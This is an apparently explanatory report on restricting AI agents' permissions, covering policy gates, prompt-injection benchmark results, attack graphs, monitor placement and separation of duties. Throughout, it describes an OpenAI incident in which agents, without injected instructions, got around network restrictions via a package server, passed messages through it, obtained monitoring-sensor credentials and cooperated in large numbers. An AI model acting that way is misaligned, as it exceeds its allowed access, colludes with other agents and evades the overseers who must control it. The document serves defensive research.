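To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain a request to change a payout account to one that the merchant had not approved. LangChain carried it out against a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a policy gate that Mellafe Zuvic designed, refused the same request. It allows a request only if the tool is on a list, restricted arguments have approved values, payments stay under a ceiling, and certain actions carry a key that prevents accidental repetition. The operator sets these limits, and the model cannot influence them.

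ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized requests in a fixed test set and all 29 from a model that could adapt to earlier refusals. It also let through all ten legitimate requests in a separate test, but ten is too few to show that false refusals are rare, since a true rate of about 25 percent could also produce no errors in ten. The audit covers defaults in public code, and Mellafe Zuvic did not examine how many companies add their own checks.

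### Three systems on benchmarks

Much of the evidence on narrower permissions comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places attackers' instructions in material an agent reads during simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Its attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In both tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, the rate fell to zero. The initial policy alone, written from the user's request and never updated, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent.

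Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before, but give no rate of false refusals. The gate also cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product over another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand.

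*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control with labels. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows among users, agents, tools and databases. Its rules forbid certain paths through this graph. For example, one rule denies a moderately or highly sensitive write action if unfiltered information from outside has reached the agent requesting it.

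SEAgent reduced attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.1 percent to zero. Attack success was also zero in all nine categories of an extended version of another benchmark, InjecAgent, where attacks on an unprotected agent had succeeded in 7 to 80 percent of cases. On a separate set of legitimate tasks, Ji and colleagues found only two false refusals, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Both occurred in tasks with three or more tools, where they made up 5.1 percent of cases.

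The effect on ordinary work is less clear. In the main test, SEAgent's tool calls were correct slightly more often than an unprotected agent's on some tasks and less often on others. When the researchers turned on the component that remembers earlier conversations, correctness fell from 73 to 68 percent on average and from 74 to 50 percent on tasks with two tools. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers, so an unforeseen kind of misuse would pass without a refusal, whereas Progent would block it by default.

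*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drawbacks of narrow permissions. A language model turns the user's request into an intent graph, a plan that lists the necessary tools, some permitted arguments and the order of the steps. The model receives only the request and the catalog of tools, so injected text cannot add to the plan. Ordinary code then checks each call in a few millionths of a second. In replayed AgentDojo logs, the full audit lowered attack success from 45.7 to 3.3 percent, but it flagged at least one call in 40 percent of legitimate tasks.

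Most of the reduction in attack success came from the simplest part of the plan, a list of permitted tools. The list alone reduced it to 10.2 percent and flagged 16 percent of legitimate tasks. Adding argument rules reduced attack success to 5.5 percent but doubled the share of legitimate tasks flagged. Shavit then exempted tools that only read the user's own data, since an attack normally does its damage when the agent writes or sends something. With all three measures, 4.3 percent of attacks still reached a harmful step, and the audit flagged 25 percent of legitimate tasks and blocked 9 percent.

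| System | Attack success, before and after | Legitimate work completed | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% to 1.0% (AgentDojo); 70.3% to 3.9% (Agent Security Bench) | About unchanged | Not reported |
| SEAgent | 39.1% to 0% (AgentDojo) | 68–75% of tool calls correct, against 63–79% without it | 0–5.1% of tasks |
| Intent graph, full audit | 45.7% to 3.3% (AgentDojo logs) | Estimated 42–49% of tasks, against 67% without it | 40% of tasks flagged, 31% blocked |
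| Intent graph, tool list and argument rules, own-data reads exempt | 45.7% to 4.3% at the harmful step (AgentDojo logs) | Estimated 49–61% of tasks, against 67% without it | 25% of tasks flagged, 9% blocked |

These rows can't be used as a ranking, partly because Ji and colleagues counted false refusals on easier tasks than Shavit did. Shavit also replayed old logs and counted a task as failed once the audit stopped a call. A live agent might have found another legitimate way to finish the task, or another way to carry out the attack.

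The models are also old. When Shavit ran AgentDojo on a newer one, GPT-5.2, the unprotected agent ignored the planted instructions in all 20 attacked runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence about older, easily misled agents than about current ones. They also cover only attacks by outsiders, whereas the agents in OpenAI's July incident misbehaved without injected instructions.

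### Authorized steps, unauthorized result

Every system described so far mainly decides whether to allow a particular call. The main weakness is that individually authorized calls can add up to a result that nobody authorized, which researchers call semantic privilege escalation. A support agent may have good reasons to read customer records and to send email, but together these permissions let it leak the customer list. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes such attacks as emergent, with harm arising "from the composition of authorized actions rather than from any single action".

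An agent that combines data sources can infer private information without taking any visible action. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers a relationship from a calendar, location data, email and contacts, none of which discloses it alone. They compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where a series of individually harmless queries can together expose one person's record. The database defenses do not carry over directly, because an agent draws on many changing sources and combines them in ordinary language. The review lists how to limit this kind of accumulation among the field's main unsolved problems.

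Formal definitions of privilege escalation solve only part of the problem. Ji and colleagues define *T*<sub>q</sub> as the smallest set of actions, including their arguments, that would fulfill a user's request *q*, and count any action outside this set as escalation. Sending an email that contains the customer list would count as escalation, since no honest request for a refund needs it. But a gate has to estimate *T*<sub>q</sub>, because nobody knows it in advance.

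*Conflux* (2026) defines privilege escalation in a way that depends less on guessing the task. An action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it at that moment. If a stranger's bug report leads the coding agent to change a workflow file, the change counts as escalation because the stranger had no right to make it. However, a whole run counts as escalation only if at least one of its actions does, so a run in which everyone involved had permission for every action doesn't count, regardless of the actions' combined effect.

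A theorem from 2000 helps explain the limits of better gates. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a single run of a program and can stop it before a forbidden step. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose every violation happens at a definite point in the run, after which no continuation could make the run acceptable.

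One of Schneider's examples was a rule against sending a message after reading a file. Each step is harmless alone, but a monitor can enforce the rule if it has recorded the read by the time the program tries to send. Accumulated harmless steps can therefore get past gates that check each call without a record of earlier ones, but not gates in general.

Some other policies are impossible for any such monitor to enforce. The policy "The agent eventually answers every customer" has no definite moment of violation, because the answer might still come. A monitor also cannot exactly enforce the rule that secret data must not influence a public message. Checking that rule requires knowing what the agent would have written had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages at all after the agent has read the secret, but this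 will block some harmless messages.

### Rules about sequences and information flow

Sequence rules address the problem of accumulation most directly, but they also block more legitimate tasks. When Shavit added the planned order of steps to a tool list and argument rules, attack success fell by another 2.2 percentage points, while the share of legitimate tasks blocked rose from 16 to 31 percent. Agents often take the right steps in an order that was not planned. A company might do better to forbid a few dangerous sequences than to prescribe the correct one for each task.

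Sequence rules also depend on good records. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed agents' existing logs through a monitor for such rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. But keeping every record can cause false alarms. Ji and colleagues note that if SEAgent kept its graph from one request to the next, it could wrongly treat a web search followed by an unrelated photo request as an attack. SEAgent therefore starts a new graph for each request and restores only the links that belong to earlier material the agent reuses.

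Information-flow tracking labels data and keeps the labels attached as the agent uses it. Some labels mark how trustworthy the source is, and others mark how sensitive the content is. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the most restrictive label among them. A gate can then block the agent from sending anything derived from customer records to an outside address, no matter how many steps the agent took to produce it.

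Restrictive labels spread. When an agent summarizes a long conversation, a single untrusted web page can make the whole summary untrusted, and the gate then refuses legitimate actions that rely on it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest separate summaries for trusted and untrusted material, or a source label for every claim. Both add work, and the labels must carry over each time the agent rewrites its notes.

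Estimates of how many tasks agents can still complete under such restrictions vary widely. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) puts task completion at about 25 percent for Fides, which has especially strict guarantees. In the paper's AgentDojo tests with the small model GPT-4o-mini, agents completed 48 percent of tasks under CaMeL, which separates the agent's plan from untrusted data, and 64 percent under Progent. They completed 69 percent under AuthGraph, Wang and colleagues' own system. The researchers had an interest in a good result, but the pattern is plausible because stricter tracking leaves an agent less freedom to use what it reads.

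AuthGraph checks where each important argument came from. If a user asks for a flight and a hotel, the flight number has to appear in the results of the flight search. A number from a hotel listing fails the check, even though booking a flight is part of the task and the number has the right format. With GPT-4o, AuthGraph lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40 to 1 percent and completed 76 percent of tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it completed 51 percent.

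Checks on sources work best when a single recognizable action, such as a booking or a payment, causes the harm. They offer less protection against an agent that learns too much from data it is allowed to read, because there may be no single later call to refuse. Surapani and colleagues mention query budgets, limits on the purposes for which an agent may use data, and human approval of sensitive conclusions, but they don't consider any of these a settled answer.

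### Official guidance and OpenAI's network restrictions

Official guidance focuses on the simpler levels. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It named three causes: tools with more functions than the task needs, overly broad permissions, and too much freedom to act without confirmation. It also advised companies to let the systems that receive an agent's requests, rather than the model, decide whether to authorize them.

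The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a control for logging the use of privileged functions under least privilege in its general catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. The control covers successful uses, which matter because using a stolen or excessive permission doesn't trigger a refusal. Logging does not solve the problem that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners raised in their purchasing agent example, where the agent's improper payments looked just like its proper ones.

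After the July incident, OpenAI narrowed its agents' network permissions. Its research clusters may now connect only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, although some can use a service that stores copies of web pages. Other workloads can fetch live pages through that service only in cases OpenAI has approved. Separate controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to keep an agent from changing its own network boundary.

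Several independent systems now raise alerts when a workload tries to get around the restrictions, whether or not it succeeds, so a blocked connection like the one on July 9 should now trigger an alert that reaches a responder.

A list of approved destinations is only as safe as the services on it, as OpenAI learned from its package server. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, so that none gives agents an easier way out.

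## Mapping the routes from an agent's permissions to harm

An agent can get further with its permissions than a list of them shows. OpenAI's agents were allowed to install software from a package server, and that server had its own internet connection. Together, these gave the agents a route out that no single permission on the list showed. Attack graphs are the standard way to find such routes in advance.

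The graph for the coding agent that may edit a repository but not deploy from it includes three points: "can edit the repository", "controls a workflow" and "can deploy to customers". If a workflow runs code that the agent has changed, an arrow leads from editing the repository to controlling the workflow. If that workflow holds the deployment credential, another arrow leads to deployment. The company can close the route by removing either arrow. If ordinary work requires both, it can at least monitor their use. A real company has thousands of accounts, services and credentials, so a program has to draw the graph.

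### Building the graph

*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints the method that Sheyner and colleagues published in 2002. Its example is a small network with a firewall and two internal machines, one of which runs a database. An intrusion detection system, which raises alarms, monitors traffic between the outside and each machine, but not traffic between the two machines.

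The input data describe which machines can connect to each other, which accept logins from another machine without a password, and what weaknesses each has. They also give the intruder's level of access on every machine (none, ordinary user or administrator) and state whether the monitor can see each kind of step. The tool then works as follows:

1. Each kind of step becomes a rule with preconditions and effects. For example, logging in without a password requires that the target machine trusts the machine the intruder is using, and it gives the intruder an ordinary user's access.
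2. A point on the graph is a full description of the network at one moment, including the intruder's access and whether an alarm has gone off. An arrow joins two points if some rule turns one into the other.
3. The analyst states what must never happen. Here, the intruder must not become administrator of the database machine without setting off an alarm.
4. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, finds all the states from which that outcome is still possible.
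5. The tool discards everything else, and what remains is the attack graph.

Sheyner and colleagues proved that the graph contains every sequence in the model that leads to the forbidden outcome, and that every state and arrow in the graph is part of such a sequence. The proof covers only the rules and machines that somebody entered into the model.

The number of states grows very quickly. The small network needed 91 yes-or-no variables, which allow 2<sup>91</sup> combinations, but only 101 states were reachable and the tool finished in about five seconds. With two more machines and four more kinds of step, 6,190 states were reachable, connected by 68,364 arrows, and the tool took two hours.

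In the same year, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik found a method that needs much less computation. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) explains that the method assumes no step ever takes away a precondition of another step. An intruder who has gained access to a machine therefore never loses it, and the order of the steps matters much less. The program can mark the access an intruder has at the start, mark whatever that makes possible, and repeat until nothing new appears, instead of listing states of the whole network. With *k* possible gains, this takes at most *k* rounds, whereas there could be 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations of gains. The program can then trace the marks back from a critical machine to find the shortest route, or every step that could help an intruder get there.

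Because of this assumption, the method can't represent an intruder who crashes a service or rewrites the firewall's rules. Lippmann and Ingols add that it may omit changes, such as new passwords, that investigators would later look for. This is a drawback for detecting misbehavior, because people often notice it through such side effects, as when agents crashed OpenAI's package server.

### Directories, clouds and groups of agents

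Many routes to harm require no software flaw, only permissions that somebody granted. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes how companies now map these routes in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of accounts and rights, which up to 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies use. The map is a graph whose points are accounts, computers and groups. An arrow from one point to another means that control of the first gives some form of access to the second. Defenders can generate the graph from the directory's own data with tools such as BloodHound, and Ngo calls this standard practice in the industry.

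Companies are supposed to sort accounts and machines into tiers, with the most critical in Tier 0, and allow no arrows from a lower tier to a higher one. Daily work keeps creating such arrows, however. If an administrator signs in to an ordinary office computer, whoever controls that computer may be able to use the administrator's access. Ngo cites a 2025 finding that about 70 percent of users in the surveyed networks had at least one route to Tier 0. An agent given an ordinary employee's account may therefore start with such a route, although the figure does not show how many of the routes are practical to use.

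Sign-ins also change the graph from hour to hour, so a day-old map may lack the current shortest route. Ngo models these temporary arrows and places decoys to give responders the most time in the worst case. Other models in the thesis rely on administrators to identify which arrows they can remove, since some permissions that look dangerous are essential to the business. All the underlying problems are computationally intractable, so Ngo uses approximations on large graphs. The thesis tests decoy placement on synthetic and real directory graphs, which provides evidence about the algorithms but not about how real intruders or agents respond.

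Cloud services have similar chains of roles. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) simulated an organization on Amazon's cloud with 250 users, 45 roles and 400 storage and computing resources. The analysis used a hypergraph, in which one link can join several points, such as a role, a type of resource and the policy that connects them. It found 12 users with unintended routes to production resources. In the paper's example, a developer's role inherits a more powerful role, which can read the production database.

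Speed matters because a company has to repeat this analysis whenever permissions change. In tests with 200 to 4,000 users, the hypergraph was about ten times as fast as an attribute-based method and four times as fast as a conventional graph. But Sitharaman and colleagues' theory predicts a 100,000-fold advantage over the attribute-based method for 1,000 users. The gap suggests that the theory leaves out most of the actual work, so the measured tenfold gain is the better guide. Some of the researchers work for security companies.

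*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes a graph whose points are agents. An arrow can run from agent *U* to agent *V* only if *U* can write to a resource that *V* reads or the two can exchange messages. The paper treats messaging as two-way even if one agent only delegates tasks to the other, because the reply can also influence the delegating agent.

The arrow also requires that the agents' permissions span distant parts of the company. The paper arranges the company's resources in a tree, from the whole company at the top down to individual databases and files. The distance between actions *a* and *b* on different resources is

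*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>,

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If a finance record and a code repository have only the company as a whole in common, *D* is 0 and the distance is at least 1/2. For two resources in the same division, *D* is 1 and the distance is between 1/8 and 1/4. The graph includes an arrow only if the largest relevant distance reaches a threshold that the company chooses.

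An analyst can then look for risky groups, such as an agent that can influence another agent authorized to approve its requests. So far, this is only a proposal with an example. The paper warns that an arrow does not prove that data flows between the agents. The threshold could also hide some cooperation. OpenAI's agents influenced one another by leaving files on a shared server, but agents doing similar evaluations may have had similar permissions, and a graph designed to show distant combinations could have left them out.

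### Choosing where to watch

A company can use the graph to decide which steps to prevent and which to monitor. Sheyner and colleagues looked for the smallest set of step types that a defender must prevent to close every route. They proved this problem NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A set that closes every route but may be larger than necessary is much easier to find.

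In the network that Longstaff and Wing reprint, one kind of step gave an outsider immediate administrator access to a machine. When that step was removed, the intruder could still reach the database, but every remaining route set off the alarm. Blocking some routes can therefore make misbehavior easier to detect even when it doesn't prevent it.

Sheyner and colleagues also calculated how much another monitor would help if detection were imperfect. With one monitor at the network's edge, an intruder who chose the best route had a 20 percent chance of reaching the database undetected. The edge monitor caught the first step of that route 80 percent of the time, but the rest of the route, between the two internal machines, was unmonitored. Adding a monitor on that link reduced the intruder's chance to 2.5 percent. Adding one on the database machine instead reduced it only to 16 percent (80 percent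 of 20 percent), because that monitor missed the relevant step 80 percent of the time. The researchers chose the detection rates arbitrarily, so these results illustrate the method rather than the value of real monitors.

For larger networks, Jajodia and Noel treat monitor placement as a set-cover problem in *IDS Sensor Placement Using Attack Graphs* (2010), a patent application based on their 2008 work. The goal in a set-cover problem is to choose, from several overlapping sets, the fewest that together contain every item. Here the items are the arrows on the attack graph, and each set contains the arrows whose traffic passes through a particular router.

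The example network has eight subnets (separate sections), with the critical machines in Subnet 3. Five arrows lie on routes to Subnet 3, and four routers carry the traffic.

| Router | Arrows that a monitor there can watch |
|---|---|
| A | 1→2, 1→4, 4→5 |
| B | 1→2, 4→5 |
| C | 1→2, 2→5, 4→5 |
| D | 2→5, 4→5, 5→3 |

The method repeatedly picks the router that covers the most arrows not yet covered. Routers A, C and D start tied at three arrows each. Jajodia and Noel break the tie in favor of arrows that few routers cover, so they choose A, the only one that covers 1→4. That leaves 2→5 and 5→3, and D covers both. Two monitors are the minimum here, since only A covers 1→4 and only D covers 5→3. For *n* arrows, this quick method needs at most about ln *n* times as many monitors as the best solution.

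Both routes from Subnet 1 to Subnet 3 end with the arrow 5→3, so a single monitor at D would watch at least one step of each. Jajodia and Noel cover every arrow because monitors often miss intrusions. They criticize an earlier approach that assumed each measure always worked and looked for the smallest set that would stop every route. With monitors at A and D, an intruder on either route has to pass a monitor three times.

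This kind of coverage guarantees only that the traffic passes a monitor. These graphs do not record how common each step is in legitimate work, so a monitor on a common step may produce many false alarms. Steps within a single subnet may never cross a router.

The graph also helps to rank alerts. Jajodia and Noel give higher priority to alerts that are fewer steps from a critical machine, and lower priority to those that aren't on a route to one. Two alerts that match consecutive steps on a route are more likely to belong to the same attack. In their example, an operator sees an alert at least three steps from the critical machines and waits, since it may be a false alarm. A second alert one step closer is stronger evidence of an attack, and the operator acts on a third, when the intruder is one step away.

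A company monitoring AI agents may not have time to wait for a third alert. It might have to pause an agent at the first alert near a critical system and investigate afterwards.

### A formal test of whether the record reveals a fault

Covering every known arrow does not prove that every harmful sequence can be recognized from the record. The closest formal property is diagnosability, from the study of faults in machines. Sampath and colleagues defined it in 1995, with a building's heating system among their examples. In *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (1996), Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues proposed using the approach to find failures in large technical systems.

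The theory treats a system's behavior as a sequence of events, of which an observer sees only some. The system is diagnosable if, after any fault, the visible events always reveal within a fixed number of further events that a fault has occurred. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) gives the definition in symbols. Let *s* be a possible run that ends with a fault, *t* a continuation of it, and *st* the two joined together. Let ℓ(*w*) be the record that a run *w* leaves. The system is diagnosable if there is a number *K* such that, for every such *s*, every *t* with at least *K* events and every possible run *w*,

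ℓ(*w*) = ℓ(*st*) implies that *w* contains a fault.

After *K* more events, every run that could have produced the record includes a fault, so the observer can be certain that one occurred.

According to *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), a system fails this test if, however long the observer waits after a fault, some faulty run leaves exactly the same record as a fault-free one. Suppose a heating valve can stick shut, and the only sensor reports whether the pump is on. The pump runs either way, so no analysis of the record can reveal the fault, but adding a water-flow sensor would.

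*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, compares four small systems in which the error itself is invisible. The systems differ in what happens after the error.

| System | What the observer sees after an error | Revealed eventually? | Revealed within a fixed number of steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A signal that occurs only in faulty runs | Yes | Yes |
| B | The same as in a fault-free run | No | No |
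| C | An empty observation that distinguishes the run from fault-free ones | Yes | Yes |
| D | The normal signal for any number of steps, then a different one permanently | Yes | No |

Eventual detection is a weak guarantee for security because, as System D shows, the harm may be done long before the signal changes. Even detection within a fixed limit of *K* events may come too late, since the definition of diagnosability counts events rather than minutes and does not mention harm. It also doesn't require anyone to respond, so a system could be perfectly diagnosable even if nobody reads its records.

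In other respects, diagnosability differs from the three conditions for conspicuous misbehavior. The observer may draw on the whole record, so no single step has to be unusual. But diagnosability requires certainty, so the test fails if even one legitimate run could leave the same record as a faulty one. A company might still want an alert when that record appears. *Diagnosability of Fuzzy Discrete Event Systems* relaxes the certainty requirement by giving each event a degree of visibility and a degree to which it may involve a failure. This is closer to how alerts work in practice, but someone has to supply the degrees.

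Checking the property is feasible for a system with a complete model. According to *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021), the 1995 test takes exponential time. It builds a second machine, called a diagnoser, that tracks every state the system could be in, given the record so far. Later tests compare pairs of runs that leave the same record, and they take only polynomial time under two technical assumptions.

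No published work appears to apply diagnosability to AI agents. *Runtime Verification* uses the word "agent", but to mean the observer. The likely obstacle is that diagnosability tests need a finite description of everything the system can do, including its normal behavior. Engineers can write one for a valve and a pump, but an agent that writes its own programs can do far more than anyone could list.

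### Whether a permission can leak

A more modest goal is to determine whether an agent could ever gain a particular permission. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can do this for every system. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* uses their result to distinguish the permissions that exist now from those that someone could acquire through permitted changes.

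Their model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can check for certain rights, add or remove rights, and create or delete rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not have it before.

The proof uses such a table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Rows represent the squares of the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on it, and commands carry out the machine's moves. The commands are written so that a certain right leaks exactly when the machine halts. A program that could always detect leaks could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

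The question is decidable in several restricted models, meaning that a program can always answer it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed this for systems where each command makes only one elementary change to the table. The question is also decidable if commands can't create new rows or columns, because the number of possible tables is then finite, though checking them may take impractically long. For the take-grant model, which represents rights as a graph and has fixed rules for passing them on, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder found a test that takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

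Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the question remains undecidable in general even if rights can never be removed. Ammann and colleagues' method avoids the problem because it bans removal and also works with a fixed list of machines and steps. The attack graphs that companies use are also finite, so the theorem does not rule out analyzing them.

The theorem matters for systems that grow without a fixed limit. If an agent can create accounts, tokens and sub-agents, each with its own permissions, a graph drawn before the agent starts may soon be incomplete. A firm cap on how many it can create would keep the problem finite, but a large cap could still make the analysis too slow.

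### Weaknesses missing from the graph

For most companies, missing data is a more immediate problem than undecidability. A review by Lippmann and Ingols describes a tool that recommended removing a file-copying program from a web server to protect another machine. The advice was wrong because the server had many other ways to receive files, which nobody had entered into the tool. The review also reports that an analyst may need ten minutes to two hours to work out the preconditions and effects of a single weakness. Network scans leave gaps too, since a scan from one address tests only a few of a firewall's rules.

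Permission lists can be incomplete in the same way. Agents used OpenAI's package-installation permissions to exchange messages, but a graph based on the intended purpose of those permissions would have had no arrow from one agent to another.

The usual reply is to assume that any component may be compromised, whether or not it has a known weakness. Lippmann and Ingols favor a similar assumption when details are missing. The analyst assumes that whoever controls a machine can attack others from it, rather than modeling every way an intruder could bring tools onto it. This needs less data and misses fewer routes.

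Treating every service as possibly compromised fills the graph with routes that may not exist. If 50 services can all connect to one another, the graph has 50 × 49 = 2,450 arrows and every other service is one step from the most critical one, so distance no longer helps to rank alerts. The company may also spend money on monitors it doesn't need, or block connections that its staff use every day.

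Lippmann and Ingols suggest using the worst-case graph as a filter. In many cases, they expect it to reveal a small set of weaknesses on a few machines that let an outsider move inward, so an analyst can check just those by hand. A simpler precaution is to assume an unknown weakness in one component at a time. This keeps the graph manageable but can miss routes that depend on two unknown weaknesses together. The review mentions a 2002 tool that tested the effect of new, unknown weaknesses in servers exposed to the internet.

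The monitors and the machines that store their logs also belong on the graph. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool, so a graph drawn on the assumption that the monitoring system was safe would have omitted a possible route to the logs.

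## Dividing authority and keeping records out of the agent's reach

Once a company knows which steps lead to serious harm, it can prevent the agent from completing at least one of them alone. This practice, called separation of duties, divides a sensitive operation so that no single party can carry it out. Suppose the coding agent can prepare a deployment, but only a separate party can release it. The agent then has to request the release, which leaves a record before any harm happens, even if the other party suspects nothing. The request stands out only if such requests are rare.

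### An accounting rule

Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. David Clark and David Wilson made it a principle of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, whereas businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records.

In a purchase, for example, one employee authorizes the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorizes the payment. An employee who did all four jobs could invent a supplier and pay it. When different people do them, a payment for goods that never arrived has no matching delivery record, which exposes the fraud unless several people conspire. A company that gives one agent access to contracts, email and payments, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example, removes this check.

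Clark and Wilson turned separation of duties into rules for software. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone has to certify that the list separates duties properly. Every approved program must write enough to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what it did. Anyone who certifies a program or changes its entry on the list may not run it.

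The rule that no one may run what they certify is especially important for agents, because an agent that can edit its own permissions can undo every other division of authority. Some companies seem willing to take this risk. In a survey by Illumio, which sells tools for isolating systems from one another, 26 percent of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

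Separation of duties fails if the parties collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random, so that someone planning fraud could not count on a colleague's help. When one agent approves another's request, this may amount to self-approval if both run the same model or take instructions from each other. About 700 of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the July attack without anyone telling them to. A second agent is therefore a weak approver unless the first cannot influence it, and even then the two may make the same mistakes.

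### Approval, temporary elevation and emergency access

The strictest arrangement requires two authorized people to approve a command before it runs. NIST's catalog of security controls calls this dual authorization. It suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and it cautions against the arrangement where safety requires an immediate response. The engineer who assigned the coding agent's task could be one approver, but that engineer wants the work finished, so someone responsible for deployments would be a better second approver.

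Temporary elevation means granting a permission for a limited time and a stated purpose. A support agent might ask for 20 minutes of access to billing records to resolve one ticket. The system refuses and logs any attempt to read the records at other times. A reviewer can compare what the agent read during the 20 minutes with what it said it needed. A draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes such grants partly because declaring the purpose creates a record before the agent acts.

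Many companies instead leave permissions in place indefinitely. In a survey commissioned by Cequence, which sells protection for software interfaces and agents, 94 percent of enterprises trusted that their agents did not have excessive permissions, but only 33 percent enforced this. Cequence blames standing permissions and late authorization checks for much of the risk.

Emergency ("break-glass") access lets someone act without prior approval and explain afterwards. In a hospital, a doctor may open the record of an unconscious patient who is not on the doctor's list, and the hospital reviews the access later. A company could let an agent restart a failed payment service at night when no engineer answers. Each use would page someone immediately, and a person would review it the next morning even if nothing went wrong.

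The review may come after the harm, so emergency access suits actions the company can reverse, such as a restart, much better than actions it can't, such as sending out customer data. Emergency access also has to remain rare, because reviewers will start to treat it as routine if an agent uses it every day. In that case, the company should either grant the permission through the normal process or find out why the agent keeps needing it.

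### One request through four roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested a system that divides authority over an agent's actions among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. One such action might be running a script that deletes old temporary files.

1. The planner drafts the action as a structured request, which gives the type of operation, the full location of the files and any arguments. It also places the script in a holding area.
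2. The policy gate checks the request against 17 rules and computes a hash of the script. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the input changes.
3. The gate allows the request, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers within a fixed time, it refuses.
4. An approval is valid for one use and only for a script with that exact hash.
5. The executor computes the hash again. If it still matches, the executor marks the approval as used and runs the script in a sandbox that limits which files it can change.
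6. The system adds the decision, the execution and the outcome to a log. The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. Each approval is tied to the script's exact contents, because the script that runs may differ from the description a person approved. Jing's first version had this weakness. When the executor began checking the file itself, the share of changes and misused approvals that the system blocked rose from 61 to 90 percent. An early version also let an agent reuse an approval, which Jing fixed by making the executor record each use.

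Jing then measured how many of 117 dangerous commands the system allowed and how many of 54 ordinary tasks it refused. The dangerous commands were disguised to get past simple rules.

| Setup | Harmful actions allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

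The four roles alone allowed almost a third of the harmful actions, and the sandbox stopped three quarters of those. The sandbox also caused all six false refusals. The gate's rules let the agent write to a temporary area that the sandbox blocked, so making the two consistent would let some of the wrongly refused work go through. The sample was only 54 tasks, so the true rate of false refusals could plausibly be from 5 to 22 percent.

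The 7.7 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran suitable commands against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6 percent) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because none of the five commands that the simulation predicted would take effect actually did. In one case, the real sandbox allowed a deletion outside the agent's workspace that it should have blocked.

Jing's results also count every request for human approval as granted. This is a cautious assumption about security, since a good approver would stop some of the remaining attacks. But it understates the disruption to legitimate work, because a task counts as completed even if it waits an hour for an answer or the system would have refused it because nobody replied.

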